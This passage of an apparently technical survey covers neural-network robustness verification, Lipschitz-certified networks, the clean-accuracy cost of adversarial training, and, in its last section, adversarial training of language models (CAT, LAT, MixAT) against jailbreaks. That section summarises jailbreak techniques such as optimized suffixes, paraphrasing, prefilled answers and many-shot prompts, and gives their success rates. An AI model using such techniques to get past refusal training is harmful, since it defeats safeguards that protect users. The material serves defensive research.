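The threshold also depends on the kind of change, so a single figure for "global robustness" would hide differences between attacks. For the adversarially trained network, the threshold is 72% when the attacker blackens a 9 × 9 square in the middle of the image and 4% when the square is in a corner. It is 37–38% when the attacker brightens the whole image by up to 0.25.

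### Verifying larger networks

VHAGaR's exact method becomes slow as networks grow. On the 550-neuron network, it often ran close to the three-hour limit under L∞ attacks without narrowing the range to a single value. Newer verifiers handle some larger problems by giving up exactness. They calculate a region that must contain every output but may also include outputs that cannot occur. If this region contains no violation, the network passes.

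The difficulty is keeping track of how close the two inputs are. If x and y can each range from 0 to 1, subtracting their ranges gives a difference of up to 1, even if the test allows only 0.1. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by writing x = m + a and y = m + b. The shared part m ranges from 0.05 to 0.95, while a and b each range from −0.05 to 0.05. This covers exactly the pairs that lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1.

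Their verifier, TwoSafe, carries three sets through the network layer by layer: the possible values for x, those for y, and the possible differences between them. Each set is a zonotope, a shape described by a center and a list of directions in which a point can move by limited amounts. If the final sets are not enough to decide the answer, TwoSafe splits the problem into two smaller ones and tries again. It ends with a proof, a real counterexample or no answer.

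The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues handled networks with up to 15 neurons. TwoSafe verified a network with 500 neurons and 561 inputs that recognizes activities such as walking from sensor readings. On inputs scaled from −1 to 1, with ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the one-sided property for a confidence threshold of 99% but ran out of time at 90%. It proved the two-sided property at 90% in about 11 seconds. At 60%, it found a counterexample, so the network can classify two nearly identical readings differently with more than 60% confidence in each.

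Depth makes the task harder. An aircraft collision-avoidance network has only 300 neurons, but they are spread over six layers, and TwoSafe took almost two hours to prove the one-sided property for it at a threshold of 70%, with ε = 0.001 and a restricted range of inputs.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. Branch and bound splits an unresolved problem into cases and bounds each one separately. Earlier versions split on whether a single neuron is active. SABRE, the new verifier, splits on which of two inputs gives a neuron the higher value. Its approach solved more problems on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, CIFAR-10, splitting on whether a neuron is active worked better at small ε.

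However, these tests cover much less of the input space than the name "global robustness" suggests. For image networks, both inputs must lie within at most 12/256 of a chosen image, a region about one and a half times as wide as the usual ε-ball on CIFAR-10. The property also limits how much one output score may change and does not depend on the label. Even so, an earlier verifier and SABRE together solved only 33 of the 158 CIFAR-10 problems.

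None of these experiments compares standard and adversarially trained versions of the same network. They show that a verifier can prove a global property for a small network, but not whether local adversarial training makes a network more likely to have that property.

### How steep a network can be

A simpler guarantee uses the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its scores can change anywhere in the input space. The score fᵢ for class i has Lipschitz constant Kᵢ if Kᵢ is the smallest number for which

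|fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)| ≤ Kᵢ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂

Any larger number also gives a valid limit. Suppose the network's first choice is class j. Within distance ε, the score for j can fall by at most Kⱼε, while the score for a rival class i can rise by at most Kᵢε. If j's lead over every rival class i is larger than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε, no change of size ε or less can alter the label.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that a classifier's scores can be Lipschitz, but its label cannot, because the label jumps at the decision boundary. Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it is hard to find a bound on this constant that is small enough to be useful.

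The usual method takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance and multiplies these factors together. The product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is more than a million.

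Leino and colleagues measured a standard CIFAR-10 network this way and got a global limit on the order of ten million under L2 distance. They also searched the ε-ball around each test image for the steepest change, which averaged only 96.2. The global limit is much too large to certify anything useful, but it doesn't show that the network is ever that steep. For a network they trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, the global limit was 15.8 and the average around test images was 3.7.

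These figures do not include a PGD-trained network, but VHAGaR's results allow a rough comparison. If a change of size ε can reduce a lead of δ to zero, the lead must somewhere change by at least δ/ε per unit of distance. Under L∞, this maximum rate is at least 38 for the adversarially trained MNIST network, 190 for the 550-neuron standard network and 735 for the 2,077-neuron one.

The adversarially trained network's function seems much gentler, but most of this advantage disappears after adjusting for the network's much smaller scores. Dividing each figure by the corresponding network's largest lead on a real digit gives about 16, 16 and 12. These are minimum values for networks with different designs, so the comparison is inconclusive, but it shows no sign that adversarial training made the steepest parts of the input space gentler relative to the network's scores on real images.

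### Training on global pairs

Hu, Shah and colleagues recommend training on the pairs that their global attack finds, but it is unclear what labels to use. In ordinary adversarial training, an altered image keeps the label of the original. A global pair may be far from every labeled image, and the network's two conflicting answers are not enough to tell which is wrong, or whether either is right. A person could label the pair if both images look like an 8, but not if both are noise.

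Training could use these pairs without labels by penalizing the difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs. This would make the output change more gradually between them, but training could also reduce the penalty by moving the decision boundary slightly, and the next search would find a pair at the new position. A network that gave every input the same output would have no penalty, so the usual loss on labeled images would have to prevent that. Each pair would also directly affect the network's outputs in only one small region, as a local adversarial example does.

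Training the network to be unsure about both inputs would fit the definitions above better. Someone would still have to decide which pairs mark a reasonable boundary and which, like two clear pictures of an 8, should get a confident answer.

### Training with an abstain class

The globally robust networks, or GloRo Nets, of Leino and colleagues avoid the labeling problem by building the Lipschitz limit into the network. If j is the class with the highest score, the score for abstaining is

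f⊥(x) = the largest value of fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all other classes i

The score for abstaining is the strongest rival's score plus the most that the gap between the top two scores could shrink. Suppose the scores are 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", with no closer rival, both limits are 2, and ε = 0.25. The score for abstaining is 3 + (2 + 2) × 0.25 = 4, so the network answers "cat". If the score for "dog" were 4.5, the score for abstaining would be 5.5 and the network would abstain.

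Whenever the network gives an answer, no change to the input of size up to ε can alter the class with the highest score. It follows that if two inputs up to 2ε apart both receive answers, those answers must be the same. If they differed, the midpoint would lie within ε of both inputs and would need to have two different highest-scoring classes, which is impossible.

Training then works as follows:

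1. Take a training image and its correct label. Abstaining is never the correct label.
2. Compute the class scores, the current Lipschitz limits and the score for abstaining.
3. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss over all the classes, including ⊥.
4. Adjust the weights to lower this loss.

The loss is high if the network is wrong or if it is right by too small a margin to certify. Training can lower the loss by increasing the margin or by reducing the Lipschitz bounds. These bounds depend on the weights and not on the input, like the penalty that adversarial training puts on a linear model. Each training image therefore pushes down the Lipschitz bound over the whole input space, without a search for pairs of inputs or labels for unfamiliar ones.

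Leino and colleagues prove that limiting steepness everywhere, rather than only around images, need not reduce how many points in a fixed set can be certified. If limits computed separately around each point can certify the whole set, some other classifier gives the same answers and can be certified on the set with one global limit. In the two-class case, that classifier's score grows steadily with distance from the boundary, so the score is equally steep everywhere. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, or that the classifier will work on new images.

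The table shows results under L2 attacks. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Clean | Robust | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 99.2% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | GloRo | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Standard | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |
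| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Standard | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |

The GloRo network is both correct and robust on somewhere between 58.4% and 69.2% of CIFAR-10 test images. Part of this gap comes from overestimating the Lipschitz constants. An optimization search found places where the network was about 70% as steep as the estimates allow. If this were the true maximum steepness, verified accuracy would rise from 58.4% to about 64%.

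Certification is also fast because the limits need computing only once, after training. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds. Randomized smoothing reached a higher verified accuracy of 64.2%, but it took more than ten hours to average predictions over noisy copies of each image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

The GloRo network never assigns different labels to two inputs within 72/255 of each other, anywhere in the input space, provided that abstaining does not count as a label. A global attack with that budget must therefore fail. This proof answers the objection that nobody can defend the whole input space, and no amount of PGD training provides one.

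However, the guarantee covers consistency, not correctness. Leino and colleagues want the network to abstain only on inputs unlike real images, but training doesn't require it to abstain on noise. The network could label a large region of noise "frog" by a wide margin and still satisfy the definition. It could also still label a picture "goose" after the picture has been gradually changed into a terrier. The published results cover test images, so they don't show how often the network abstains on other inputs.

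### Larger certified networks

Later work has mainly aimed to make the Lipschitz limits tighter and the networks larger. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) limit the Lipschitz constant of the whole network during training. Exact versions of this constraint become too large to solve, so they replace it with smaller constraints on each layer, projected onto random low-dimensional subspaces. They report competitive accuracy and much better Lipschitz limits on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

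Another way to prevent overestimation is to use layers that never stretch any distance, such as rotations and other orthogonal matrices. The limit for any number of these layers stacked together is 1, so the error in the earlier two-layer example cannot build up. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this design. An ordinary training step would turn an orthogonal matrix into one that stretches some distances, so *LipNeXt* keeps each update within the set of orthogonal matrices. Training steps are small in large networks, so an approximation to this update that takes little compute is accurate enough. The method removes the small accumulated errors once in each pass over the data.

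Convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights over the image, needed a different solution. The researchers prove that a convolution that acts on one channel at a time and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if its grid has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore combines information from neighboring positions by shifting some of the features one step in each direction.

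Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion parameters, and its results kept improving with size. On ImageNet, it raised verified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier networks for perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 1.

These guarantees still cover only small changes by the standards of adversarial training. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount t gives an L2 distance of about 55t. An L2 certificate for 36/255 therefore covers L∞ attacks only up to about 0.65/255, compared with the usual 8/255. For 224 × 224 ImageNet images, an L2 budget of 1 covers almost the same L∞ change, 0.66/255. Leino and colleagues note that their method could use L∞ directly, but that multiplying the layers' limits would then give a loose bound.

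## What adversarial training costs in accuracy on clean inputs

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, 7.9 percentage points fewer than its counterpart with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues, who measured how far apart image classes lie, point out that practical systems rarely receive adversarial inputs. A designer may prefer to go without robustness if it lowers accuracy on all other inputs.

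### How large the cost is

A fair comparison keeps the architecture the same. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists clean accuracy next to the lowest robust accuracy any known attack has achieved. Its tables include a standard network for each of two common architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-28-10, a wider relative with 28 layers.

| Dataset and ε | Architecture | Training | Clean | Robust |
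|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, with extra photographs (2019) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, with generated images (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Adversarial (2019) | 62.56% | 29.22% |
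| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Adversarial (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training fell from 5.1 percentage points to 2.3 in four years, while robust accuracy rose by almost eight points. On ImageNet, the loss was still 12.5 points in 2020, even with an ε half as large as the one used on CIFAR-10.

The true loss in clean accuracy is probably larger than 2.3 points, because the adversarially trained network also learned from generated images, which might improve a standard network too. The loss also depends on the baseline. Bunzel (2026) reports 96.0% for a standard WideResNet-28-10 in *VanillaBench*, which would raise the loss to 3.6 points.

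Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with standard networks of the same or a related architecture. On average, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean inputs by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 attacks of size 0.5, the average drop was only 3.5 points. About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody has published a standard accuracy for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 drop falls to 14.0 points and the others change little. These averages include many old networks, so they reflect the field's history more than its best current methods.

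The leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The top ImageNet network has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%. The best standard networks of any architecture reach a clean accuracy of 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest entry dated from 2024, so progress on this benchmark has slowed or moved elsewhere.

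Some entries recover clean accuracy by combining two networks. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a standard classifier and a robust one, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It has higher clean accuracy than the standard WideResNet-28-10 in the table, but its standard classifier is a much deeper network.

### The argument that the cost is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some of the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, because the fragile features that a robust network gives up help on clean inputs. They prove this for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. One reliable feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η for one label and −η for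 the other.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 also has a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A standard classifier will therefore rely on the weak features and reach almost perfect accuracy.

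An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The sign of their average is then correct only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the problem. After the attack, an input whose reliable feature is correct looks exactly like a clean input of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. Whenever it gets one of them right, it gets the matching attacked input wrong. It can therefore be right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose reliable feature is correct. These make up 95% of the total, so its robust accuracy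 is at most 19%. In general, a clean error of δ limits robust accuracy to 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy.

More training data cannot help, because the limit comes from the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier. Adding the weakly correlated pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

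### The reply from class separation

Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. For each dataset, they measured the smallest L∞ distance between any two images from different classes.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images | Closest training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
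| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". In every row, the classes are more than 2ε apart, so the ε-balls around images of different classes do not touch. The last two datasets needed a little cleaning to meet this condition. In SVHN, for instance, Yang and colleagues removed three images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels.

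If all possible images were separated like this, the classifier described earlier, which chooses the class with the nearest possible member, would be accurate and robust. A CIFAR-10 cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. An attack of 0.031 can move it at most 0.031 away from the cats and no closer than 0.181 to any other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

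In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, examples of the two classes can be arbitrarily close because normal distributions are unbounded. The trade-off they prove also applies only if ε is at least the full gap between the two means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification but comes from current training methods.

However, the measured distances can't settle the matter, because a sample from the artificial task would pass the same test. With 10,000 random features, any two examples differ substantially in at least one. In a sample of 50,000, the closest pair with different labels would be more than 4 apart, while 2ε is only 0.12. A classifier could be both accurate and robust on that sample, but only by memorizing it, and it would fail on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets, not the underlying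 distribution. They expect very close pairs of images from different classes to be too rare to appear in a test set.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) also provides direct evidence that CIFAR-10 classes are closer together than the photographs suggest. In a small study, people viewed images that AutoAttack had altered to fool a very robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from their responses that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. A change of 8/255 can therefore sometimes alter an image of a horse enough that people would no longer call it a horse. This limits robust accuracy more directly than clean accuracy, but it weakens the claim that the classes are safely separated at this ε.

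Results on the training images fit the view that the network's difficulty is learning from limited data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on its training images, but 83.51% and 43.51% on test images. On SVHN, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, raised one robust network's robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41% and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, compared with 96.66% clean accuracy for a standard network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised robust networks' clean accuracy by less than two points.

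Some of the loss in clean accuracy also comes from using full-strength attacks on training images near the decision boundary. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the CIFAR-10 training images that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual ε, could push across the boundary. They reduced the training attack on these images to that level or removed it. The network's final robustness hardly changed, and the weaker attack raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. Part of the accuracy loss therefore seems avoidable without giving up much robustness, though this result doesn't show that all of it is.

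### Adjusting the trade with TRADES

The training method TRADES lets its user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple identity:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. For example, a network with 84.46% clean accuracy and 48.58% robust accuracy has a robust error of 51.42%. This consists of 15.54 percentage points of error on clean inputs and 35.88 points of boundary error, where an attack can change a correct answer to a wrong one.

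TRADES gives each kind of error its own term. In the form that people use in practice, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) sets out, training minimizes the average of

L(θ, x, y) + β · [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)) ]

Here p(x) is the network's class probabilities on x, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes any change in the network's prediction within the ε-ball, whether or not that prediction is correct. Ordinary PGD training instead trains the network to give the correct label at the worst point in the ball. A larger β puts more weight on robustness.

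Yang and colleagues trained networks at several values of β and attacked them with ten-step PGD, at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | Restricted ImageNet clean | Restricted ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% | 93.47% | 7.89% |
| PGD | 83.51% | 43.51% | 90.33% | 82.25% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 92.27% | 79.90% |
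| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 88.92% | 82.13% |

On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the same change increased robust accuracy by 4.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. Both clean accuracy (85.55%) and robust accuracy (46.63%) were higher on CIFAR-10 at β = 3 than at β = 1, so these networks had not reached the point where raising one must lower the other. Almost all of the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 was already lost at β = 1.

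*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a newer method with the same uneven trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The method varies the size of the training attack and adjusts how often the network trains on clean images. Doubling the weight on clean images raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.19% to 94.56% and lowered its accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. The same change improved both accuracies for the smaller ResNet-18.

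### More data and larger networks

Extra training data has narrowed the gap more than any choice of β. Croce and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks from the same 2020 work, both with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture. The one trained without extra data has 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy, and the one trained with it has 91.10% and 65.87%.

Network size has a smaller effect on clean accuracy. With the 2023 method that uses generated images, moving from WideResNet-28-10 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.25% and robust accuracy from 67.31% to 70.69%.

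Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The exponent β is fitted and is unrelated to the β in TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they get. In the full version, B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The plateau near 90% robust accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this formula and is about the level Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people. Reaching it with current methods would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. Their best network, which leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, used 300 million generated images and a little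 over 10^21 operations.

The fitted loss combines errors on clean and attacked images, so it does not predict how far the clean-accuracy gap will close. If Tsipras and colleagues' argument applies to photographs, some gap should remain even with unlimited data, whereas if Yang and colleagues are right, it should eventually vanish. The gap has shrunk as datasets have grown, which favors Yang and colleagues, but nobody has published the accuracy of a standard network with the leading network's architecture, let alone one trained on the same 300 million images.

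### When clean accuracy rises

Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when there is very little training data. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy than standard training when the subsets were small, especially on MNIST. The attacked images act as extra training data that helps the network learn to ignore irrelevant changes. As the subsets grew, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered accuracy.

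Adversarial training on the whole MNIST training set can also match or slightly exceed the clean accuracy of standard training. Yang and colleagues' larger MNIST network reached 99.59% with TRADES at β = 6 and 99.51% with standard training, a difference of eight test images in 10,000. On their smaller network, the same TRADES setting lowered clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%, so network capacity seems to matter.

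On harder datasets, such cases are rare. Bunzel found only two networks that beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points. One is a WideResNet-70-16 trained against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with extra data. Its baseline is a smaller standard network, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training helped.

### Does the cost buy non-local protection?

Lower clean accuracy might be worth accepting if adversarial training also protected networks far from the training images. The best test would compare a standard and an adversarially trained network with similar clean accuracy. The measurements by Salvatore and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because the leaderboard lists the clean accuracy of their networks.

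The standard network has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, and one of the most robust networks has 93.27%, about 1.5 points lower. The standard network is confident about noise in every class. For the robust one, searches that started from noise led to recognizable pictures in three classes, and the most robust networks generally required much longer searches. A network's behavior far from the data can therefore change a lot with little loss of clean accuracy. But the robust network also has a larger architecture and is probably less confident in general, so the difference may not come from adversarial training alone.

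Among the adversarially trained networks whose samples Salvatore and colleagues show, a greater loss of clean accuracy did not bring more protection against non-local attacks. The network with the lowest clean accuracy, 83.34%, still assigned noise to every class with high confidence. Samples were recognizable for two classes in a network with 88.25% clean accuracy and for three in the one with 93.27%. Better training methods and more data seem to improve clean accuracy, local robustness and behavior far from the data together.

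Corrupted images, such as those with added noise, blur or fog, test a network on unfamiliar inputs without an attacker. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Croce and colleagues list 73.46% accuracy for the standard network. An adversarially trained network does slightly better, at 76.78%, despite a clean accuracy of only 85.32%. On corrupted ImageNet images, the adversarially trained network does slightly worse than a standard ResNet-50, with 36.09% against 39.48%. Adversarially trained networks are again particularly weak on fog. In a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, the standard network classified 74.4% correctly, and three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

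No study compares adversarially trained and standard networks of similar clean accuracy under attacks that search the whole input space. Hu and colleagues did not report clean accuracy after adversarial training, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen did not test a standard version of their adversarially trained network. Zimmerli and colleagues attacked 36 models without limiting the size of the change, but none of the models had been trained on attacks inside an ε-ball. Leino and colleagues compared their globally robust CIFAR-10 network with a standard one and found that its clean accuracy was 8.7 points lower, with a guarantee that covered an L2 budget of only 36/255. They used a different training method, so this result does not show the effect of local adversarial training.

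## Language models trained against small internal perturbations

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get an answer anyway. These attacks, called jailbreaks, are non-local because the attacker can write any text. The most direct defense would search for the most damaging wording at every training step, but this is slow. Text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), so the search cannot move gradually from one wording to another and has to test many candidates. R2D2, an early method that trains on text attacks, needs about 2,570 passes through the model to make one adversarial prompt.

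Many researchers therefore perturb the model's internal numbers instead. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that PGD can shift slightly, as it does with pixels. The shifted embeddings generally match no real token, so nobody could type them. A reworded request has different tokens and often more of them, so it usually lies outside the region that the training attack searched. Because the training attacks and the real attacks hardly overlap, language models are a hard test of whether local training gives non-local protection.

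### Perturbing the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT). Their training data pair each harmful request x with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. Training works as follows:

1. Convert the request into embeddings and add a change δᵢ to the embedding of each token i.
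2. Adjust these changes for ten gradient steps to make the harmful answer ŷ more likely, keeping the L2 length of every δᵢ at most ε.
3. Hold the changes fixed and compute the loss on the perturbed request.
4. Add the usual loss on an ordinary request u with a good answer v.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the total, and attack the updated model afresh.

The total loss is

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(v | u)

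The first term rewards the safe answer, the second penalizes the harmful one, and the third keeps the model useful. If the safe answer has a probability of 0.2 under attack and the harmful one 0.5, the first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.01, the sum falls to −4.5. The second term could fall without limit as the harmful answer became less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues weaken each of the first two terms once it passes a cutoff.

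The perturbation limit ε is between 5% and 10% of the average size of a model's embeddings. It applies to each token separately, so in a 20-token request, each of the 20 embeddings can move by up to ε. Each adversarial example takes 20 passes through the model, and training needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied why training on perturbed embeddings should help against text attacks, using a linear transformer, a much simplified language model. They proved an upper limit on its error when an attacker changes the inputs, and this limit falls as the ε used on the embeddings during training grows. In their model an embedding is a linear function of the input, so it makes sense that resistance to embedding changes carries over to input changes. But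 the attacker in the proof can move each input only a limited distance, so the result does not cover a complete rewording.

### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes its changes deeper in the network. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb this stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, but only for tokens in the request. PGD chooses the perturbations at all four layers together to make a harmful answer more likely, with a separate L2 limit for each layer. The training loss again rewards the safe answer and penalizes the harmful one.

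Deeper layers represent more abstract features, so Sheshadri and colleagues expected the training to affect more of the mechanisms that produce the unwanted behavior. If they are right, a small change at such a layer might have the same effect as a large change in wording.

The table shows attack success on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The middle column gives results for refusal training without perturbations, and the last column gives results for the same kind of training with both LAT and perturbed embeddings.

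| Text attack | Original | Refusal training only | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimized suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

An optimized suffix is a string of tokens that a search adds to the request. Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against suffixes, but only the perturbations helped against rewriting. However, when Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma, a small Google model, with their own method but without the perturbations, it became no more robust. How much the perturbations contribute therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training.

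### Text attacks that the training did not use

Fu and Wang tested CAT on six models against six text attacks, four that optimize tokens and two that reword the request. The table shows the average success rate over the six attacks. It also shows a win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the model's answers on ordinary tasks to those of an older reference model.

| Model | Attack success before | After CAT | Win rate before | After CAT |
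|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

The training attack produced no text, yet text attacks became much less successful on every model. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on small perturbations can protect against inputs outside the ε-balls. However, the success rate of one token-level attack on Llama-2 rose slightly, from 5.6% to 8.0%.

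Averages also don't show that different attacks break different requests. *MixAT* (2025) therefore counts a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds. The table shows its results for Llama-3-8B. The test used only 40 harmful requests, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Training | Optimized suffix | Rewriting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% |
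| CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| LAT, released model | 0.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 52.5% | 22.5% | 70.0% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% |

Here CAT protected the model against suffixes but not against rewriting. Fu and Wang had found that the success rate of the same rewriting attack fell from 41.8% to 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, so the result depends heavily on the model and on how each group runs the training and the attack. Still, an attacker who could try every method would have gotten harmful answers almost as often after CAT as before.

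### Moving the center of the ball

The MixAT method keeps the small perturbations but applies half of them to paraphrases of the harmful requests instead of the original wording. The blind-spot attack on images similarly keeps the usual ε but starts from an altered picture. In MixAT, the defender rather than the attacker chooses the new starting points.

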